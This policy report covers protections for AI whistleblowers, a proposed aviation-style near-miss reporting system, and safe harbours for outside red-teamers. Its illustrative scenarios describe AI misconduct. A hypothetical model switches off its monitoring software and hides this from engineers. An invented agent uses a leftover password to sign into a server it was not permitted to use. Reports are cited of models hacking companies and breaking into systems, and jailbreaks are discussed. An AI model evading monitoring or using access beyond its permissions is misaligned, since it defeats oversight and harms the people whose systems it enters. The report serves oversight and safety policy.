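In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that sweeping secrecy clauses kept them from speaking up, and that whistleblower laws offered no help with dangers that were still legal. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

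1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
2. They should give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. They should support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff may raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
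4. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. The letter also relied on voluntary promises from companies, which nobody could have enforced. Legislators have since turned parts of the first two requests into law, but they have been much more cautious about protecting employees who speak to the public.

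### California's two levels of protection

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended clear whistleblower protections in June 2025 because they can reveal more than developers choose to disclose. That September, the state adopted the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI had identified only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. The number has probably risen since, because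 newer models tend to use more computing power.

California's general whistleblower law already protected any employee who reported a violation of law to a government agency or to a manager. SB 53 gives employees more violations to report by requiring large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it and avoid materially false statements about it. An employee who sees the company break its published framework can therefore report a breach of state law. This makes safety promises easier to enforce, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less and word their frameworks vaguely.

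SB 53 lets a smaller group, called covered employees, report dangers that break no law. It defines them as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could include everyone who works on information security or only the few people in charge of catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. Winshell (2025) says in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group. One advantage of a narrow group is that its members are likely to understand the risks they report. But an engineer who comes across a danger outside her own job has to guess whether the law covers her before she reports it.

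Covered employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but the danger must result from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control. The Institute for Law & AI observes that a risk of 49 deaths is too small to qualify, and that a risk of hundreds of deaths may not qualify if the deaths would happen at different times and in different ways.

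The testers' jailbreak would probably fall outside this definition, even if hackers could do a lot of damage with it, because a person would be directing the attack. The testers would instead have to show that the company had broken its own framework, misled the public or violated some other law.

Under SB 53, covered employees may take their concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that "federal authority", which the law does not define, includes members of Congress.

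Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Luskin (2025) criticises the law overall in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but welcomes its protection of internal reporting and its requirement that companies remind staff of their rights.

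Reporting anonymously may not conceal an employee's identity in practice. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company to look for the reporter, and if only eight people saw a failed test, the company may be able to work out who reported it. An employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she can sue over retaliation only if she had "reasonable cause" for that belief. Someone who reports an honest hunch could therefore be identified and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliates.

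SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making these protected reports. This partly meets the first request in the "Right to Warn" letter, but the law does not ban all non-disparagement agreements. A company might still try to enforce one against a former employee who criticises it in a newspaper.

An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have done the same for independent reasons even if she had not made the report. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other staff from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend that relief. If the employee wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

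The state's own penalty for breaking the whistleblower rules is small. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. The threat of damages and publicity from a lawsuit is a stronger deterrent, but the employee has to bring the suit.

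### The European Union and Connecticut

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 these have included breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Like most American whistleblower laws, the Directive ties protection to lawbreaking. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer that ignores a serious danger may therefore be breaking the law, so a European researcher can often report the danger as a breach.

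The Directive covers far more people than SB 53. It protects employees, self-employed contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for the report. The Institute for Law & AI considers SB 53's lack of protection for relatives a serious omission in California, where both partners in a couple often work in the AI industry.

Under the Directive, a worker may report inside the company or directly to an authority. For general-purpose models, that authority is the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and the Office can reply to senders without learning their identity.

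The Directive also protects workers who disclose publicly if they first reported to an authority and received no appropriate response within a set time, usually three months, or if they have good reason to expect imminent danger to the public, retaliation for reporting to an authority, or a cover-up. This is close to the fourth request of the "Right to Warn" letter, but the Directive defines when other channels have failed. National laws set the remedies, but the Directive's minimum rules ban retaliation and require employers to prove that they had other reasons for how they treated the worker.

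Connecticut enacted AI whistleblower provisions in 2026, which a researcher employed under that state's law would check first. The table compares the protections in California and the EU with those in the main federal bill, which is not law.

| | SB 53, covered employees | California, all employees | EU Directive, for the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, but not contractors | Workers, contractors, applicants and former staff | Current and former employees; accounts differ on contractors |
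| What | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of any law, including SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Security vulnerabilities, legal violations and failures to deal with specific dangers |
| To whom | Attorney General, federal authority, managers or colleagues with authority to act | Government agencies, managers or colleagues with authority to act | The company, national authorities or the AI Office; the public under conditions | Congress, the Justice Department or a manager |
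| Remedy | Lawsuit, temporary relief and legal fees | Lawsuit and temporary relief | Ban on retaliation, with remedies under national law | Reinstatement and double back pay |

### Federal proposals in December 2026

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate with senators from both parties. It would protect workers who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger does not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. It would also stop companies from making staff agree in advance to settle such disputes in private arbitration. Legisletter's *S. 1792* summarises the remedies as reinstatement and double the back pay owed.

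The bill has broad support but has made little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups endorsed it in a letter to the chairman of the committee handling it. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

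A second route is the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly identical protections to it. Sayidali and colleagues say this version improves on the original bill by including contractors, while Legal 500 says the original already includes them. The difference matters to outside testers, who would need to check the definition of a covered individual in whichever text advances. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating over the defence bill on 1 December, though the push it describes concerned exports of AI chips.

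The third proposal was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft with its own whistleblower protections. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft, split it into 11 bills and put the safety rules for frontier models in a separate FRONTIER Act, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). None of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

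The FRONTIER Act could also weaken existing protections. Trahan's office told Saxena that the federal package would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Californian workers could lose protection if Congress replaced all of the state's SB 53 without including equivalent whistleblower clauses. By December Trahan was reportedly rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, which probably helps, although Grassley's bill never depended on one party.

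### Company policies and joint letters

Companies can go further than the law requires. OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy gives staff several internal routes, including an anonymous hotline, prohibits retaliation and acknowledges their right to go to government agencies. In that month's version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, with reports about the executive in charge of it going to the board. Anthropic also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly or from revealing that the clauses existed.

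OpenAI's policy covers a wider range of complaints, while Anthropic's promise deals more directly with the secret clauses that caused the 2024 dispute. Both companies can change their policies, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its earlier commitment to pause training. A policy protects workers more reliably if it is also in their employment contracts, because a court can then enforce it. Someone comparing policies should check who reads the reports, what happens if a report is about that person, and whether contractors and former staff are covered.

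Employees can also raise concerns jointly. The "Right to Warn" letter had signatories from two rival companies, and in July 2026 AI workers from different companies signed another joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A joint letter shows hesitant colleagues that others share their worry, and a company that punishes one signatory among many has to explain why it singled that person out. Staff can also use a joint letter when they object to the direction of the whole industry and have no specific event to report through a legal channel.

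The signatories still have little legal protection. SB 53 does not protect public statements or let staff at different developers exchange confidential test results. American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it excludes supervisors and may not cover warnings about danger to the public. Signatories who want to be safe therefore have to write in general terms and leave out the evidence that would persuade a sceptic.

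### One researcher's choices

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco works for a large frontier developer. She finds that a new model has been switching off part of the software that monitors it and hiding this from the engineers. Nobody was testing for such behaviour when it happened. The company plans to let the model run much of its internal computing in two weeks, and she thinks the model could escape control and do enormous damage.

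An employee who has seen logs that she believes point to a catastrophe starts with her manager. SB 53 protects this conversation if she is a covered employee and has reasonable cause for her belief, so she explains which logs she saw and why they concern her. She keeps a dated record of the conversation. She does not copy the logs to her own computer, because that would give the company a separate reason to dismiss her.

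If her manager does nothing, she can use the anonymous internal channel. She will receive monthly updates, and directors will see her report within about three months. That schedule is too slow to help her much because the company plans to start in two weeks, so her report should give the start date and ask for a decision before then.

She can next report to the Attorney General, who runs a whistleblower hotline. If the model's deception clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe, the company may also have had a legal duty to report it to the state within 15 days. After that, any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company failed to do so can report the failure as a violation. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this usefully gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have filed a report.

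The Attorney General may not be able to stop the company's plan because, according to the Institute for Law & AI, the office has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken. The institute also says SB 53 does not require the office to keep the researcher's identity confidential. The state exempts her report from public records requests, but officials may share it with other parts of government.

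If she goes to a journalist, SB 53 no longer clearly protects her, even if the danger is imminent. The company could dismiss her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. She could reduce the risk by discussing only public facts and her own opinions, but that would leave the journalist with little to publish. Her own lawyer, not the company's, should review her plan before she contacts a journalist.

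The same discovery would leave other people in different positions:

- A contractor who tests the model for the company has no protection under SB 53. One who works full-time for the company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee. Companies often hire outsiders for this kind of testing, so the gap affects people who are likely to find problems.
- Staff at an outside evaluation firm have no protection from retaliation either, and the developer can simply stop hiring the firm.
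- A colleague in London falls outside California's employment law. British law protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law, and in some circumstances it protects disclosure to the press.
- A colleague in Paris can use the AI Office's tool and has the Directive's protection. The researcher in San Francisco can send a report through the same tool, but SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the protected recipients.
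- A foreign researcher in California on a work visa has the same rights as her American colleagues but may have only about 60 days to find a new employer if she loses her job. A lawsuit takes much longer, so temporary relief matters a great deal to her.

Work for the government may be another exception. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a researcher on a secret defence project should check what the contract says about disclosures.

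### Confidentiality and mistaken reports

Companies object that whistleblowers can expose trade secrets or show attackers how to exploit a flaw. This objection is stronger against disclosure to the press than against a report to a competent authority, because publication can't be undone. SB 53 limits who can receive reports and requires officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report on. The "Right to Warn" signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets when they speak publicly. An employee can also usually report a failed safeguard without explaining how to defeat it.

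The other objection is that employees make mistakes. A researcher who sees one failed test may not know that another team has added a second safeguard. Mistakes reported inside the company take little staff time to resolve. If a company received 20 reports a year (an invented number) and spent 50 hours on each, the total would be 1,000 hours, roughly half of one employee's working year. The monthly updates also give the company a chance to explain what the researcher missed.

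A mistaken report to the government can do far more harm. The US order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 showed how quickly officials can act on a warning that the developer disputes, though the order did not come from an employee's report. Whistleblower laws protect people who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong, but not people who invent claims. The EU Directive also requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information. If honest mistakes were punished too, most people with something true to report would stay silent, because they are rarely certain that they are right.

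The better safeguard is a regulator that can tell a serious report from a weak one before it acts. The Institute for Law & AI says California's agencies still need access to specialised expertise to do this. Each year from January 2027, the Attorney General must send the state legislature and governor anonymised information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. This may give the first indication of how many people use the law.

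## Running a confidential reporting system for near misses

People who see a near miss need a way to report what happened without starting an investigation. Unlike whistleblowers, who usually accuse someone, they often have nobody to accuse except themselves, because the near miss came from their own mistake or from behaviour that nobody expected. Aviation workers in the United States have been able to make such reports since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which many proposals for AI take as their model.

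### How aviation came to collect near misses

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic clearance on the way into Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died, according to a presentation by NASA (2021), the US space agency. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United's pilots heard about it, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for warning other airlines.

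The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 and then asked NASA to receive the reports. The FAA recognised that its role in enforcing the rules a pilot might have broken "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", as quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA. NASA does not police pilots, and it already employed researchers who studied human error. The FAA agreed to fund the system, and NASA began running it on 15 April 1976.

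The current rules are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Anyone may report a danger, and people who report get two separate protections. First, the FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, to take enforcement action. Second, the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for a violation if the person reported it to NASA and meets four conditions:

1. The violation was accidental.
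2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
4. The person can prove that she filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The waiver is narrower than immunity, though people often call it that. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule, and it can act on anything it learns from another source. Because NASA does not pass on the pilot's name, the waiver is only useful when the FAA has another source. A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed her mistake therefore has a good reason to report it straight away.

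A person who reports a near miss to NASA can prove that they filed without NASA revealing anything. The form has a strip with their name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy. If the FAA opens a case, the person shows it the strip. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

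### From a pilot's report to an alert

Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are pilots, retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA bars them from holding continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify a point, but only before NASA returns the identification strip, because afterwards it no longer knows whom to call. NASA then removes identifying details, destroys the original and adds the more useful reports to a public database.

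If a report describes a hazard that someone could fix, NASA sends a de-identified alert to the organisation responsible. It issues Alert Bulletins for urgent hazards and For Your Information notices for others, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly call. NASA cannot order a repair. In 2023 Los Angeles airport responded to one notice by agreeing to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could misread in bad weather. Another notice led the FAA to correct a mismatch between two navigation charts.

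ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000 a month. In 50 years, NASA counts over 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, roughly one alert for every 280 reports. Most reports are therefore useful as part of a pattern or as a lesson in NASA's monthly newsletter. The number of reports is a poor guide to how common a danger is, because people choose what to report and, as NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns, NASA does not verify the reports.

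NASA, which runs ASRS, credits it with a large part in several safety changes. These include crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and share decisions, and the sterile cockpit rule of 1981, which bans non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight. ASRS reports also contributed to the early development of a collision-avoidance system. These are NASA's claims about its own program, and the changes had many causes. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS prevented.

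### Why railways and hospitals did worse

NASA also runs a system for American railways, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, or less than 3%. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Having NASA as a trusted host was not enough to get most companies to take part. The figure counts companies regardless of size, so it does not show what share of railway workers could use the system.

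The most important difference is probably that a pilot can report to ASRS without her airline's permission, while C3RS depends on companies choosing to take part. The FAA also involved the aviation industry early in the design of ASRS, which Wei and Heim consider one reason for the system's success.

Hospitals have many near misses to learn from. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. But many doctors worry that a report will end up in court. In a survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law protected reports from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. The survey recorded intentions rather than behavior, but it suggests why copying the FAA's waiver would not work well in medicine. The FAA can waive a penalty for pilots because it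 imposes that penalty itself, while a health regulator that waived its own fines would still leave doctors open to lawsuits from patients.

AI developers are more like the hospitals and railways. Staff mainly fear their employers, and the companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity at least as much as fines.

### Senator Warner's proposal

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill proposing a voluntary AI reporting system on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced that its agent had broken into Hugging Face. Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes the system as "modeled after the aviation industry's safety reporting framework". As of August, the bill had no co-sponsors and had made no further progress, according to FYI's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026).

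The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to set up an incident reporting system. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers could report confirmed or suspected incidents. NIST would review the reports, identify causes and publish anonymised descriptions in a database, giving priority to critical infrastructure, severe risks and widely used systems. Reports would be exempt from federal and state public records laws, and a company that filed one would not lose trade secret protection.

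The resemblance to aviation is weaker than Warner's announcement suggests. The bill does not waive penalties or ban the use of reports in enforcement. Its liability shield applies to a separate pilot programme in which AI companies that serve the federal government exchange intelligence about foreign threats. NIST would have to protect the identity of "any affected party", but the bill does not make clear whether this includes the person who reported.

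### Designing the AI version

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries. They found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite choices. A system can't encourage people to admit mistakes if the government also uses it to find offenders. An AI near-miss system should therefore concentrate on learning and leave punishment to other bodies. Its designers still have six other choices to make.

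The host should have no power to punish and should not work closely with those who do. NIST is suitable in that it is mainly a standards body. But under Warner's bill, its director would also notify the Attorney General when a company released a frontier model without first giving the National Security Agency access to it, and fines would start at $100,000 a day. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American AI safety institute. The centre's director joined the talks about restoring access to Anthropic's models after the June export controls, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so companies may not consider NIST neutral. A separate body with government funding and an agreement like NASA's would be safer. Its analysts would need to understand frontier models, and many suitable people have worked for the developers,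 so the ban on continuing employment should extend to owning company shares.

Individuals should be able to report without their employer's permission. Warner's list of reporters does not mention individual employees, although they are often the first to notice a near miss. Contractors, outside testers and people at businesses that use AI should be eligible too. Whistleblower laws protect only some of these people, so Congress would have to make the host a lawful recipient of confidential information. Companies should also be able to send copies of reports from their internal systems, as ASRS allows.

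The system needs a definition of a near miss that people can apply without a lawyer. Warner's bill covers events that "materially" increase the risk of danger to life, health, property or the environment. This includes near misses, but reporters will disagree about what that word means, and NIST would have to publish guidance on it. A more practical definition has three parts: something actually happened, an AI system crossed a limit or a safeguard failed, and serious harm could easily have followed if the circumstances had been slightly different. By this definition, the testers' jailbreak is a flaw and not a near miss, unless someone has used it outside a controlled test. Evaluators often try to provoke bad behaviour, so behaviour during a test should count as a near miss only if it goes beyond the limits of the test or a safeguard meant to contain it fails. People who are unsure should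 file anyway and let the analysts decide.

The law should stop regulators, employers and people who sue the company from using a near-miss report, or anything derived from it, against the person or company that filed it. Regulators should also waive fines for accidental violations reported within 10 days, unless the violation involved a crime or caused harm. Records that exist independently of the report, such as the company's own logs, should remain available to regulators and courts so that a company can't hide evidence by filing a report.

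Logs are a bigger problem for AI than for aviation. An agent's log may record every step it took, along with passwords, customer data and methods that an attacker could copy. Reporters should send a written account and, if they are allowed to, short excerpts with the secrets removed. The host does not need the model or its training data. A company that reports should keep the full log for a fixed period, say 90 days, in case the analysts have questions. The host should delete names, as NASA does, but keep the de-identified technical record, because researchers may not understand the behaviour until a year later. Keeping these records makes the database attractive to thieves, so the host needs strong security.

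Reporters should hear what came of their reports. NASA can't write to them once it has returned the strip, so they have to rely on its newsletter and database. An AI host could give each reporter a random code that opens a private page showing whether the report led to an alert and how companies responded. The first version should include this page, since some railways left C3RS because they saw no results.

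### One report, from filing to alert

In an invented example, an engineer at an AI developer is testing an agent on a copy of the company's billing software. Its only permission is to edit that copy. On Monday the agent runs short of computing power, finds a password that someone left in a settings file and signs in to another of the company's servers. It tries to start extra jobs there, but the server is full and refuses them, and nothing breaks. The engineer finds out on Tuesday when she reads the log.

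She files a report on Wednesday. She describes the agent's task, its permissions, what it did and what stopped it, but leaves out the password. The host sends her a dated receipt and a code to track the case.

Two analysts read the report by the following Wednesday and agree that it describes a near miss, because the agent would have run unauthorised jobs if the server had not been full. One of them calls the engineer and learns that the instructions had told the agent to finish the job "whatever it takes", and that the monitoring software had sent a warning to a mailbox that nobody checked. The engineer had not thought to include either detail. The host then deletes her contact details.

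The analyst searches the database and finds two earlier reports of agents using leftover passwords, one from a university and one from a software company. One such case could be a fluke, but three suggest a weakness that other organisations probably share. The host sends an alert to security contacts at developers and testing firms, marked AMBER+STRICT so that it stays inside those organisations. The analyst rewrites the account as follows:

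| In the engineer's report | In the alert |
|---|---|
| The names of the company and the model | "An organisation testing an AI agent" |
| The exact date | "In recent months" |
| Billing software | "A business program" |
| A password in a settings file | Unchanged, because the lesson depends on it |
| An unread warning from the monitoring software | Unchanged, for the same reason |
| Excerpts from the log | A three-step summary |

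The alert advises organisations to search their test systems for stored passwords and to block connections in the network instead of relying on instructions to the agent. It also advises them to make sure a person receives the monitoring software's warnings. The alert does not explain why the model went beyond its task, because nobody knows yet. The host asks each recipient to reply within 30 days and posts a summary of the replies on the engineer's private page. A shorter version appears in a public newsletter the next month.

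Warner's bill would require NIST to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident. This would help NIST get the facts right, but the company would also learn that someone on its staff had probably reported the incident. The host should consult the developer only if the company filed the report itself or the reporter agreed during the call.

If the agent had entered and damaged another company's server, the event would not have been a near miss. The engineer's company might have had a legal duty to report it to an authority, and the waiver would not have applied.

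### Where the aviation analogy breaks down

De-identification works better when a report could have come from many people or companies. ASRS received 4,695 reports in February 2026 from airline and air taxi pilots alone, according to NASA. If only five companies could have built the model described in an alert, a reader has a one in five chance of guessing the right one. If the alert mentions a feature that only two of them offer, the chance rises to one in two. Colleagues of the engineer who reported the event may recognise it at once.

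Reporters are harder to identify if the host accepts reports from the many organisations that use AI agents. The host can also hold a report that isn't urgent until similar ones arrive from elsewhere. If similar reports arrive every two months on average, waiting until there are three delays the first by about four months. Urgent alerts can't wait that long and should go to a restricted group. Some events are so unusual that no rewriting will disguise them. The analyst should explain this during the call and, unless there is a serious danger to others, let the reporter decide whether the host may send the alert.

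Causes are also harder to establish in AI. A pilot can describe how she understood a clearance, but an agent's explanation may not match the process that led to its behaviour, and the agent may behave differently when someone repeats the test. This limits what people can learn from an alert, though perhaps less than it seems, because a warning can be useful without explaining the cause. It would have helped the crew of TWA 514 to know that another crew had misread the same clearance and nearly hit the mountain, even without a theory of human error.

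Many AI near misses may have similarly ordinary causes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Lau and colleagues report that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Other developers could check for that fault without knowing how the model reasons. Near-miss reports are less likely to help with a model that hides what it does, because people may not notice that anything happened.

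The lack of a licence is harder to get around. The FAA can let a pilot keep flying, which she badly wants. AI engineers have no licence to lose, and a waiver of fines is worth little to companies that face few fines, though it will be worth more if governments pass more rules for AI. Until then, protection from lawsuits and from employers has to provide most of the incentive. Pilots also have a personal reason to report because they are on board the aircraft, whereas an AI company that warns its competitors mostly helps them and protects other people.

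Wei and Heim doubt that the FAA's voluntary systems are the right model for AI. Besides citing competition, they point out that AI harms occur in many industries and that labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, hardly exist in AI companies. Operators of a new AI reporting system should therefore expect few reports at first, and should not take a low number in the first year as evidence that AI is safe.

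### Whether immunity shields negligence

A careless company might skip precautions, report every near miss and never pay a fine. The FAA's conditions partly address this, since its waiver excludes deliberate violations and the agency can still record violations for which it waives the fine. A similar waiver for AI would not apply to events that caused harm, so people harmed by an AI system would lose nothing.

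Two of the FAA's conditions need changes before they can apply to companies. A pilot can be expected to go five years without a violation, but a company with thousands of staff may not, so a strict rule would exclude the largest developers almost permanently. It would be better to refuse the waiver only for a repeat of the same kind of violation. The word "accidental" also needs a tighter definition, because a company that leaves a test system connected to the internet to save time doesn't intend an attack but does choose to take the risk.

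Past alerts can help regulators tell an honest mistake from negligence. The first company whose agent finds a leftover password can plausibly claim it did not foresee this. Six months after an alert about leftover passwords, a company that has ignored the advice has a much weaker excuse and should not receive the waiver. This rule should apply to every company that could have received the alert, because otherwise a company could protect itself by refusing to join the reporting system.

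## Letting outside researchers test systems and report flaws

People outside AI companies find many of the flaws in the companies' models. Academic and independent researchers have shown that safeguards can be weaker in languages with little written material online, and that customers can remove safeguards by training a model further. Unlike the company testers in the earlier examples, these researchers looked for flaws without being asked, and the company's rules may forbid what they did.

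### How the rules deter outside testers

Researchers need an account to test most leading models, and they must accept the company's terms of service to open one. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven developers and found that the terms for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibit jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards. Companies wrote these terms to deter criminals, but researchers also have to try to get past a safeguard to test it.

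Companies usually penalize researchers by suspending their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors, while he was documenting what he called its plagiarism problem. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies. A suspension can also end a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same account.

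Lawsuits are less likely but more frightening. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation, and lawyers disagree about whether tricking a model with words counts as unauthorised access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act applies to people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. In a 2024 copyright case, OpenAI argued that *The New York Times* had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence.

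Longpre and colleagues say that researchers respond by choosing milder problems, sharing results only with close contacts, or studying models they can download and run themselves, where no company can suspend them. Their evidence comes from informal talks among themselves and other colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do such research. The sample leaves out the people most deterred by the rules, so the paper may understate the problem.

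### Legal and technical safe harbours

The 2024 paper asks companies to make two voluntary promises. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue or threaten good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their research as authorised under the computer fraud law, make no claim under the copyright law and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

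The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts, because a company can still suspend the account of a researcher it can't sue. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeals process and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It would also run an access programme with independent review of applications, and would not restrict research just because the results might hurt the company.

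In return, researchers would test only the systems that the policy covers, avoid harming users or disrupting services, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it immediately and delete her copies.

How well a safe harbour protects a researcher depends on who decides whether she acted in good faith. When the paper appeared, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question in their safe harbours. A company with that power could withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that the company is not the only judge of good faith, so that a researcher could defend her conduct in court.

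A company's promise not to sue researchers does not bind prosecutors, so only governments can protect researchers from criminal charges. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that good-faith security research should not lead to charges, but that policy covers only tests for security flaws, while many AI safety tests look for other problems, such as bias or dangerous advice. Generating some kinds of images is a crime whatever the purpose. In 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators.

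Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the exact scope remained unclear, according to the paper. The other safe harbours in the paper covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Two years later, in *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) still called protection for good-faith researchers essential and acknowledged difficult open questions about their liability.

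### Whether safe harbours shelter attackers

Companies worry that a criminal who is caught misusing a model will claim to be a researcher. The legal safe harbour deals with this fairly well, because it protects people based on what they did, whatever their job title. Someone who sold a jailbreak, used it on a victim or never reported it would have broken the conditions, and the company could still sue.

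Protecting researchers from account blocks is harder than protecting them from legal action. A court can review everything a person did, but a company has to decide whether to block an account while the requests are arriving, and a researcher's requests may look exactly like an attacker's. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a university or non-profit could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse through the access keys it hands out, or that the company could keep its normal filters and promise a fair appeal afterwards. Advance approval avoids interruptions but could exclude researchers without connections. Appeals are open to anyone, but they are slow.

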